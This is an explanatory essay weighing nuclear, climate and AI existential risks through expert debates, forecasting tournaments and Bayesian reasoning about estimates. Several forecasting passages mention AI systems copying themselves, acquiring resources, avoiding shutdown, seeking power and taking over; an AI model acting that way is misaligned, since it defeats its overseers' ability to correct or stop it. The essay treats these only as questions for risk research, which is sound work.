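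Shulman accepted much of this. He agreed that people should not focus on nuclear war as a direct extinction risk, and thought Ord's estimate was too high. He would judge efforts to feed poor neutral countries during a nuclear winter by the lives they saved per dollar, as GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does with health programmes. He thought concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, biological risks.

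But he thought Grilo had greatly underestimated how much worse the future would be after a war that destroyed the current nuclear powers. Such a war could end international cooperation and undo features of liberal democracy that might not arise again. Secret stocks of biological weapons would be much more likely to be released all at once, just as defences against them broke down.

Shulman's main example is a war between NATO and Russia that wrecks the Western economies and their supply of computer chips. China would then dominate the world while advanced AI was being built, and Shulman thinks there would be a substantial risk of a permanent dictatorship. The example is more plausible without a severe nuclear winter, since a famine that also ruined China would leave it unable to dominate other countries.

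Even so, Shulman has favoured giving nuclear work that doesn't involve AI less than 1% of what he would add to AI work. He thinks the near-term risks from AI are larger and more likely, and that work on them is more tractable and more neglected. An unusually powerful way to prevent nuclear war could help future generations a great deal, but such opportunities are "extremely scarce". He also guesses that any project that helped future generations enough to compete with AI work would look tremendous at saving people alive today, and that most of its funding should come from donors who value that.

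Grilo answered that the best way to reduce an indirect harm is usually to work on it directly. If the worst effect of a nuclear war is permanent dictatorship, then research on how dictatorships become permanent, or work to make China more democratic, may achieve more than nuclear projects designed to save lives. He thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same project were best at both saving lives and preventing permanent dictatorship. By his count, funders aligned with effective altruism had influenced about $15.3 million of spending on nuclear risk, mostly aimed at the immediate damage. He also suspected that most of the risk of global totalitarianism does not involve any major catastrophe. If so, preventing nuclear war would leave most of that risk in place.

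Grilo's principle is a good default, and it counts strongly against funding famine relief as a way to protect democracy. It counts less against preventing the war itself, because that would avoid the dictatorship, the released diseases and the broken supply chains together. There may also be no effective way to work on a risk directly. For example, if the outcome of AI development depended mainly on relations between the great powers, technical safety research might achieve less than diplomacy.

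Grilo and Shulman also disagreed about how likely a permanent dictatorship is. Grilo would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to one through AI this century was below 1 in 100 million. Shulman does not think permanent rule is a remote possibility in a future where China's Communist Party leads in advanced AI. Neither offered a model to support his view. 80,000 Hours accepts that locked-in values could be a catastrophe, but thinks the direction of any change in values after a war is very hard to predict.

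The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead had suggested that a global catastrophe would probably leave the world less democratic. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026), who writes under a forum name, replied that the places most likely to survive a nuclear winter, such as Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, are unusually democratic. OscarD also used the AI model Claude to list 74 major civilisations, and counted about four in which democracy seems to have arisen independently. As OscarD says, this evidence is weak because such classifications are messy and industrial societies might become democratic for other reasons.

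David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after such disasters, raised the most important objection in a comment on the essay. Even if good values eventually return, they may return too late, because advanced AI built during a bad period could make that period's values permanent. OscarD's evidence is therefore most relevant if a war delays AI by generations, and less relevant to Shulman's example, in which one great power survives and keeps building AI.

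### Is indirect risk ten times direct risk?

Earlier versions of 80,000 Hours' profiles put the indirect existential risk from nuclear war at about ten times the direct risk, and the indirect risk from climate change at most ten times the direct risk. Later estimates do not support a fixed ratio.

| Source | Risk | Direct | Indirect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton | Nuclear war | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
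| 80,000 Hours, current profile | Nuclear war | Part of a total of 1 in 10,000 | No more likely than direct | 1 or less |
| 80,000 Hours, current profile | Climate change | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | At least 100 |
| Halstead, best guess | Climate change | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Halstead, pessimistic | Climate change | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |

Ord has explained that allowing for the collapse of civilisation, as well as extinction, roughly doubled several of the estimates in *The Precipice*. Ord's working assumption was that a collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, but with a 90% chance of recovery. Ord did not include the wider effects of a risk, such as how living on the brink of nuclear war harms cooperation on other problems.

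There is no reason for the ratio to stay constant. New evidence that the planet is unlikely to warm by 10°C lowers the direct risk from climate change, but it hardly affects the chance that 3°C of warming leads to a war. The tenfold rule would lower both by the same proportion. Applying it to Grilo's figure would also make the indirect risk from nuclear war negligible, without any study of how such a war would affect democracies or chip factories.

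The rule fails even more clearly for AI, because ten times Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is 100%. A multiplier that works only for small risks will tend to narrow the gap between them and AI, regardless of the evidence.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a country attacks to stop a rival's AI project and the resulting war leaves behind a dictatorship that uses AI to rule forever. A nuclear specialist and an AI specialist could each include this chance in their estimates. Adding their estimates would then count the same catastrophe twice, giving it a 2 in 1,000 chance.

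It is reasonable to count the risk of a war caused by the race when valuing work on each problem, because preventing either the race or the war would remove it. But the benefit of doing both is less than the sum of their separate benefits. If one programme halved the chance of the race and another halved the chance that a race led to war, each alone would reduce the risk by 0.5 in 1,000. Together they would reduce it by 0.75 in 1,000, because each would leave less risk for the other to remove.

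Broad labels also cover more catastrophes than narrow ones. Grilo noted that the estimated risk grows as the label widens from language models to AI, then to computers and finally to subatomic particles. That does not mean donors should fund work on subatomic particles. If AI can cause a catastrophe through nuclear war, counting that catastrophe entirely as AI risk does little to help a donor choose between alignment research and a hotline between governments.

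Another mistake is to count indirect effects for one risk but not the others. Climate change could make pandemics and wars worse, but pandemics could also make wars more likely, and a war could end cooperation on climate. As 80,000 Hours argues, climate change would rank above other dangers only if it worsened them more than they worsen each other, and by enough to outweigh their larger direct risks.

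With equal treatment, the links are unlikely to move nuclear war ahead of AI for anyone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI risk. If there is a 1 in 10 chance of a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity, that war would have to make an existential catastrophe almost certain for the two risks to be equal. For someone who puts AI risk at 1 in 100, they would be equal if such a war raised the chance of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. That is a high figure, but someone who shared Shulman's fears about dictatorship could defend it.

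### Would delaying AI raise total risk?

Delaying advanced AI would give people more time to make it safe, but the danger of nuclear war would continue in the meantime. The delay matters most if safe AI would end that danger when it arrived. Then a delay reduces total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk of nuclear war during the extra years.

The table shows how large that reduction must be for a ten-year delay, if the risk from AI would otherwise be 10%. The two highest nuclear figures come from 80,000 Hours' list of estimates. Denkenberger explained that they measure the expected loss of humanity's long-term potential, so they include lasting damage short of an existential catastrophe. The 0.3% came from a poll of researchers, and Denkenberger's own estimate is lower.

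| Nuclear risk | Added by ten years' delay | Share of the AI risk that the delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per century (80,000 Hours) | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 per century (Ord) | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% per year (Anders Sandberg, 2018) | 1% | 9% |
| 0.3% per year (Denkenberger's poll, 2018) | 3% | 27% |

With either of the first two estimates, almost any useful delay would be worth it for humanity's long-term future. With the last, a delay that cut AI risk from 10% to 8% would do more harm than good. People who put great weight on the indirect effects of nuclear war therefore have more reason than others to worry about a long delay, unless they think AI is the main cause of the nuclear danger.

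Nuclear war also threatens people alive today. A 1 in 10 chance of a huge nuclear war by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1.4% per decade. Such a war would kill at least 800 million people, so the expected death toll from ten more years of this danger is at least 11 million.

But nuclear risk may not build up evenly. If the risk is highest during an AI race, a delay would postpone much of the danger instead of adding to it. Cotton-Barratt thinks that a lasting slowdown would help, but that a temporary pause could make things worse if some states kept working in secret or if progress was more explosive afterwards. A pause would be more useful if governments used it to agree on how to share power over AI, since this would reduce the pressure to rush and the reasons to attack.

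## Do experts change their estimates when they see new evidence?

Ord, Carlsmith and Christiano each gave a personal judgement of the risk from AI, and a donor who reads all three has no obvious way to choose between their estimates. One response is to gather many informed people, let them argue, and see whether their estimates converge. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, tried this in 2022 and found very little agreement. Its newer surveys suggest that events may change forecasts more than debate does.

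### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, published an interview in which Karger, one of the organisers, described its four stages:

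1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that each had both kinds of member, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Participants wrote about five million words explaining their forecasts at every stage. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also tested bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, because this might be an early sign of skill on questions that nobody can check for decades.

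Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people survived, and a catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The table gives the median final forecasts for 2100. The experts specialise in the danger concerned, except in the last two rows, which cover experts of every kind.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
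| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | about 3% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The experts' extinction estimates are seven or eight times the superforecasters', but both groups think extinction from AI is about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. That ratio matters more than the level of the estimates when comparing the scale of two problems. Ord put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear weapons.

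This may be partly because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports. If a gloomy outlook raises all of someone's estimates in the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. Climate change came up mainly in shorter-range questions, so the tournament is much less useful for ranking it.

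The ranking depends on which harm people want to prevent. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. A donor who trusts them would rank nuclear war first if the aim is to prevent mass death, but AI first if the aim is to prevent extinction.

Experts and superforecasters differed only by a factor of two on the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that about 1 in 15 nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction for the experts, and about 1 in 54 for the superforecasters. Both figures are far more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours' estimates, which imply that 1 in 1,000 such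 wars would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. However, only 13 nuclear experts answered, and a ratio of medians is a rough guide to what any individual believed.

### Why few minds changed

The institute concluded that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite financial rewards for persuading others. The largest exception was the risk of extinction from AI, where the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. This more than halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

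Superforecasters moved away from the experts' view. Karger was reluctant to attribute even the experts' change to persuasion, because news about AI safety during those months might have reassured them. Dropout could also have contributed. About 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and a median can fall without anyone changing their mind if the most worried people leave.

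Participants who commented on the announcement had more practical explanations. One had often had conversations in which both people changed their minds, but could not recall this happening in a comment thread where people reply at different times, and had wanted to set up calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast, waited what felt like more than a week for replies, and by then had forgotten the reasoning. Teams consisted of a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and many notes looked hastily written. One person wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

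Some of the arguments were also poor. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. The two made no progress. In other exchanges, participants revised their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-range questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Their overestimate is consistent with looking for confirming evidence, but it could also happen if worried people mostly talk to other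 worried people.

The tournament is a weak test of whether experts respond to new evidence, because much of what participants shared with each other was argument rather than new evidence. An AI specialist who had already considered the superforecasters' objections had little reason to change their estimate on hearing them again. Even so, people on both sides learned that many capable colleagues disagreed with them, and most seem to have given this little weight.

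### Whose forecasts have been more accurate?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

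Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating how fast it would progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the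 median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a group's median forecast to the opinion of its most prominent member.

In the follow-up, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk across the tournament, so the AI experts' smaller error on the Olympiad does not show that they are right about extinction. Knowing how fast AI will improve is also different from knowing whether people can control it. The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to distrust their dates for future AI abilities, but only a weak reason to raise their extinction estimate from 0.38% to 3%.

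If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that will still not show which group judged the risk better, because both thought this outcome very likely. The superforecasters gave it a 99.6% chance and the experts 97%.

Both samples were also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert median may reflect that movement's views as well as knowledge of the subject. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the risks were not real. The most worried experts may have been too busy to join because they were trying to prevent disasters.

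Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group most of whose members have very strong records, put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, and the group says it leans towards effective altruism because it recruited some members through social connections. However, the tournament participants who best predicted their colleagues' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, though predicting colleagues is very different from predicting a catastrophe.

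Karger advises people to try both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures and see whether their decision changes, rather than choose which group to trust. Both groups think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. But a plan that makes sense only if the risk of extinction from AI is at least 1% depends on trusting the experts over the superforecasters, and the resolved questions don't justify much confidence in that choice.

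### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. It recruited 11 specialists who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

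The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each median changed by a fifth, but the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

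The organisers found moderate evidence that the two sides had listened to each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of their disagreement. One of the best questions the organisers found for 2030 was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average.

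The two groups agreed more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking tasks by 2100. The worried group put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

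They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals dangerous enough to threaten extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. Worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

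One reader thought that if a long argument fails to persuade skilled forecasters, it is probably not an exception to the rule that long arguments usually turn out wrong. This is somewhat persuasive, because the superforecasters had less at stake in the answer than people who work on AI risk. It would be more persuasive if the project had also tested both groups on a subject neither cared about, which would show whether superforecasters judge long arguments well or just dismiss them all.

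For donors, the agreement about the next thousand years may matter more than the gap in estimates for 2100. Someone who expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who will know far more about the technology. But if the danger is likely around 2045, people working today may have to solve the problem.

### Which evidence would change a forecast?

In another project, the institute's researchers tried to identify in advance which events would change people's estimates. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would make them more or less worried that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high the risk would be if it did or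 did not happen. Linking such questions produces the "conditional tree" of the title, with a different risk estimate at the end of each branch.

The researchers scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much the answer should change a forecast on average. A question about a dramatic event scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen. For example, sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought the METR question had about a 1% chance of resolving yes, and a yes would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1%. In a simplified calculation, a no would have to lower that estimate to about 0.091% for their beliefs to be consistent.

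> expected change = (1% × 0.9) + (99% × 0.009) ≈ 0.018 percentage points

Another question might have an even chance of a yes, with a yes raising the estimate to 0.13% and a no lowering it to 0.07%. Its expected change is 0.03 percentage points, so it is more informative, even though neither answer would be very surprising. A question scores zero if no answer would change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data page gives the example of someone who would put the risk at 3% whether or not a deadly cyberattack occurred.

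The researchers used a standardised version of the score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum possible value. They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from public forecasting websites. These are some of the highest-scoring questions from each source:

| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
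| Do AI systems shut many people out of money, voting or other basic rights by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Do developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Does research on aligning superintelligent AI succeed? | Websites | 0.28% |
| Do machines match human intelligence? | Websites | 0.14% |

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The comparison comes from only eight people, who had to make difficult judgements quickly. All were superforecasters who were relatively sceptical about AI risk. Experts who were more worried about AI risk learned more from questions about alignment.

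The scores still suggest that a donor following the news should look for visible harm from AI, and for how governments and companies respond to it, because these would change more minds than progress in many AI abilities. In the adversarial collaboration too, such progress was a weak guide to whether people would change their minds about the danger. Unfortunately, the most informative question in the table would be answered yes only after AI had killed many people, when it might be too late to use the answer.

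### Odds and percentages

The wording of a question can change people's answers far more than months of debate can. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, close to the estimates from experts and superforecasters.

The researchers then asked again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X", and showed people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

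The format and the examples changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the result. Readers of the announcement disagreed about which mattered more. In follow-up work, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. These people probably meant that extinction was very unlikely and had no particular number in mind.

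Examples can also improve an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The right answer is around 1 in 50,000. Nobody has a comparable figure for human extinction, so the public's second answers may be no more accurate than the first.

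When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because experts have already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a thousandfold fall would transform the debate. It would cut the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI to about 1 in 260,000.

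This could distort comparisons between the risks. Carlsmith multiplied percentages between 40% and 95% to estimate AI risk, while Halstead multiplied odds as small as 1 in 500,000 to estimate climate risk. Some of the gap between their results may come from this difference rather than from the dangers themselves. The tournament's figures for AI and nuclear weapons are safer to compare, because its organisers asked about both in the same way.

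### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers to the same question nine months apart. The panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9.

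Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating of AI's importance rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved, from 0.36 points to 0.17, without any organised attempt at persuasion. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. This doesn't necessarily mean they were stubborn, since one point on the scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity. The scale doesn't measure AI's danger, so the convergence may not extend to estimates of catastrophe.

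Events have continued to overtake some of the panel's forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A year later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts three hours. An Anthropic model passed that mark in METR's tests before the survey closed. Forecasters sometimes expect too much, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a coding test on which forecasts were close to 90%, but the best score was nearer 80%.

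For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how the speed of AI progress would affect the danger. The median expert saw a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and 67% in the rapid one.

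This is compatible with the finding that AI abilities are a weak guide to risk, because the two scenarios are much further apart than a good and a bad year of test results, and the questions are about a catastrophe rather than extinction. One person's estimate should also change by less than the fivefold difference between the scenarios. Someone who thought the slow and rapid cases equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would start with a risk of 6%. Learning that progress was rapid would raise their estimate to 10%.

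These answers are predictions about how people would respond, and the experts may respond differently. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this from 2030, when their questions begin to resolve, by comparing how much forecasters change their estimates with how much they said they would.

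## How far should one study move an estimate?

Probability theory gives a rule for how much new evidence should change an estimate. People rarely write down the two inputs it needs, which are how sure they were before they read the study and how wrong the study might be. If a study puts a risk a hundred times below a donor's estimate, the donor might be right to cut that estimate by a factor of 2.5 or 40, depending on those inputs.

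### Bayes' rule and shrinkage

Bayes' rule compares how well two rival hypotheses predicted the evidence:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that modern cities would burn in firestorms after a nuclear attack. Researchers then burn samples of modern building materials and get a lot of soot. Suppose this result was 80% likely if cities would burn in firestorms and 20% likely if they wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so the donor's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A result that was equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the donor's odds, even if it gets a lot of attention.

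Most risk studies report a number rather than a yes or no. A common shortcut treats both the estimate held beforehand (the prior) and the study's result as bell curves. The new estimate (the posterior) is then centred on a weighted average of the two:

> new centre = (prior ÷ prior error² + study ÷ study error²) ÷ (1 ÷ prior error² + 1 ÷ study error²)

"Error" here means the standard deviation, so the truth has about a 68% chance of lying within one error of the centre. Each number's weight is one divided by its error squared (the variance), so doubling a study's error cuts its weight to a quarter. Statisticians call the pull of an estimate towards the prior "shrinkage".

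For very small probabilities the formula works better in powers of ten, because people tend to misjudge them by factors rather than by percentage points. On that scale 1 in 1,000 is −3 and 1 in 100,000 is −5. Suppose a donor's prior is centred on 1 in 1,000, with an error of one order of magnitude, and a new study reports 1 in 100,000. If the study's error is two orders of magnitude, it gets a quarter of the prior's weight:

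> (−3 × 1 + −5 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = −3.4

That is about 1 in 2,500. The table shows the result for more precise studies too.

| Study's error | Study's share of the weight | New centre | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study yet | 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 80 |
| Two orders of magnitude | 20% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 300 |
| One order of magnitude | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Half an order of magnitude | 80% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

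### Why decisions need the average

Donors should act on the last column rather than the one before it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a risk is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The central guess is practically zero, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and the expected number of deaths depends on the overall chance.

The average lies above the centre because mistakes in the two directions have unequal effects. If the right figure is ten times higher than 1 in 1,000, the risk is greater by 9 in 1,000. If it is ten times lower, the risk is smaller by only 0.9 in 1,000. For a bell curve in powers of ten, which statisticians call a log-normal distribution, the average is the centre multiplied by e^(2.65 × error²), with the error in orders of magnitude. An error of one order of magnitude therefore multiplies the centre by about 14. (The table also caps every probability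 at 100%, which lowers its first average from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 80.)

A study can therefore lower the risk a donor should act on just by confirming the donor's best guess. If the study had reported 1 in 1,000, with an error of one order of magnitude, the best guess would have stayed the same. The donor would have become surer of it, so the average would have fallen from 1 in 80 to about 1 in 270. Better estimates of climate sensitivity lowered the chance of extreme warming in much the same way.

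The average also depends heavily on the highest values the donor considers possible. With a prior error of two orders of magnitude, the formula would multiply the centre by about 40,000 and give a probability above 100%, so a donor that uncertain has to decide how high the risk could plausibly be.

### Karnofsky's argument and the 2013 reply

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky brought shrinkage into debates about giving. He criticised donors who multiply several rough guesses to estimate the good done per dollar, then give wherever the estimate is highest. Some of these donors argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

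Karnofsky objected that this ignores how reliable each estimate is. It would rank a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating website avoided the problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same adjustment lowers the first restaurant to about 3.97 and the second to 4.70. The site gave no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it moved to a weaker prior, meaning fewer imaginary reviews. The adjustment is harder to make for charities, because nobody knows how much good the average charity does or which charities belong in the average.

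Shrinkage can give a larger claim a lower expected value than a smaller one. Suppose the value of a person's possible actions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a new action is worth X, with an error that is also X. The formula then gives an expected value of X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, because the error grows with the claim. Assuming that the claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless does not have this effect, since a ten-thousandth of X still grows without limit as X grows.

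Ord agreed in a comment that donors should shrink their estimates, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was right for cases with extreme stakes. Another reader, David Barry, showed how much depends on the width of the prior. Suppose a charity that saves a life for $100 is among the best 5%. A typical charity then needs about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, but only about $260 if they span one.

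A longer reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), made a similar objection. Under Karnofsky's bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the average is about 10^22 times less likely than the average. Anyone who starts from that prior has almost ruled out very effective charities before seeing any evidence. The reply argued that nothing in our experience justifies this.

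The reply used an invented charity to show how shrinkage works without a bell curve. The charity's work has a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. An analyst gets the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analyst reports 100, the likelihood ratio in favour of 100 is 4, but the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54, because 100 was so unlikely to begin with. That supports Karnofsky. But if two more analysts independently reported 100, the possibility of 100 would contribute more to the expected value than the possibility of 1, so enough independent evidence can overcome a sceptical prior.

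Some high-stakes estimates also have solid evidence behind them. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, or about a 1 in a million chance per century. Surveys costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact of that size. According to the reply, if such an impact would kill everyone, the surveys saved one expected life for every $10,000, compared with about $1,000 per life for international aid. The surveys would be as cost-effective as aid if humanity's entire future were worth ten times as much as everyone now alive.

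The most practical point in the reply is that if a researcher has already lowered a result because it seemed too extreme, a reader who lowers it again for the same reason goes too far. Ord's figures for existential risk are overall judgements that already include a prior, so readers should adjust them only where their own starting views differ from Ord's. The raw output of a soot model, however, usually needs the full adjustment.

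Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, called the reduction of global catastrophic risks a promising cause and denied that shrinkage rules out giving to prevent extinction. Karnofsky wanted donors to shrink the estimated value of an action, not to lower every uncertain probability. Someone can also give an event a tiny probability without being very confident in that number. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how rare highly valuable actions are. It affects AI more than nuclear war or climate change, because estimates of AI risk rest mostly on judgement.

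### The optimiser's curse

The highest of several estimates probably came first partly because it was too high, even if each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. Smith and Winkler described this formally in 2006 and called it the optimiser's curse.

Suppose nuclear war, climate change and AI were equally dangerous, and researchers estimated each risk with an independent error of one order of magnitude. The highest estimate would typically be about seven times too high, and about 50 times the lowest. With ten equal risks, the highest would typically be about 35 times too high. Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times higher than his estimates for both of the other risks. Errors of this size would make one of three equal risks appear that far above both others only about 7% of the time. Random error may therefore explain part of AI's lead, but probably not all of it.

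The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising new causes, based its *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* on one week of desk research. It estimated that lobbying the United States, Russia and China to limit their arsenals to about 350 warheads each (roughly what China had at the time) would be about 5,000 times as cost-effective as giving to one of GiveWell's top charities. But CEARCH said the figure would almost certainly fall with deeper research, because its earlier estimates had fallen and because of the optimiser's curse.

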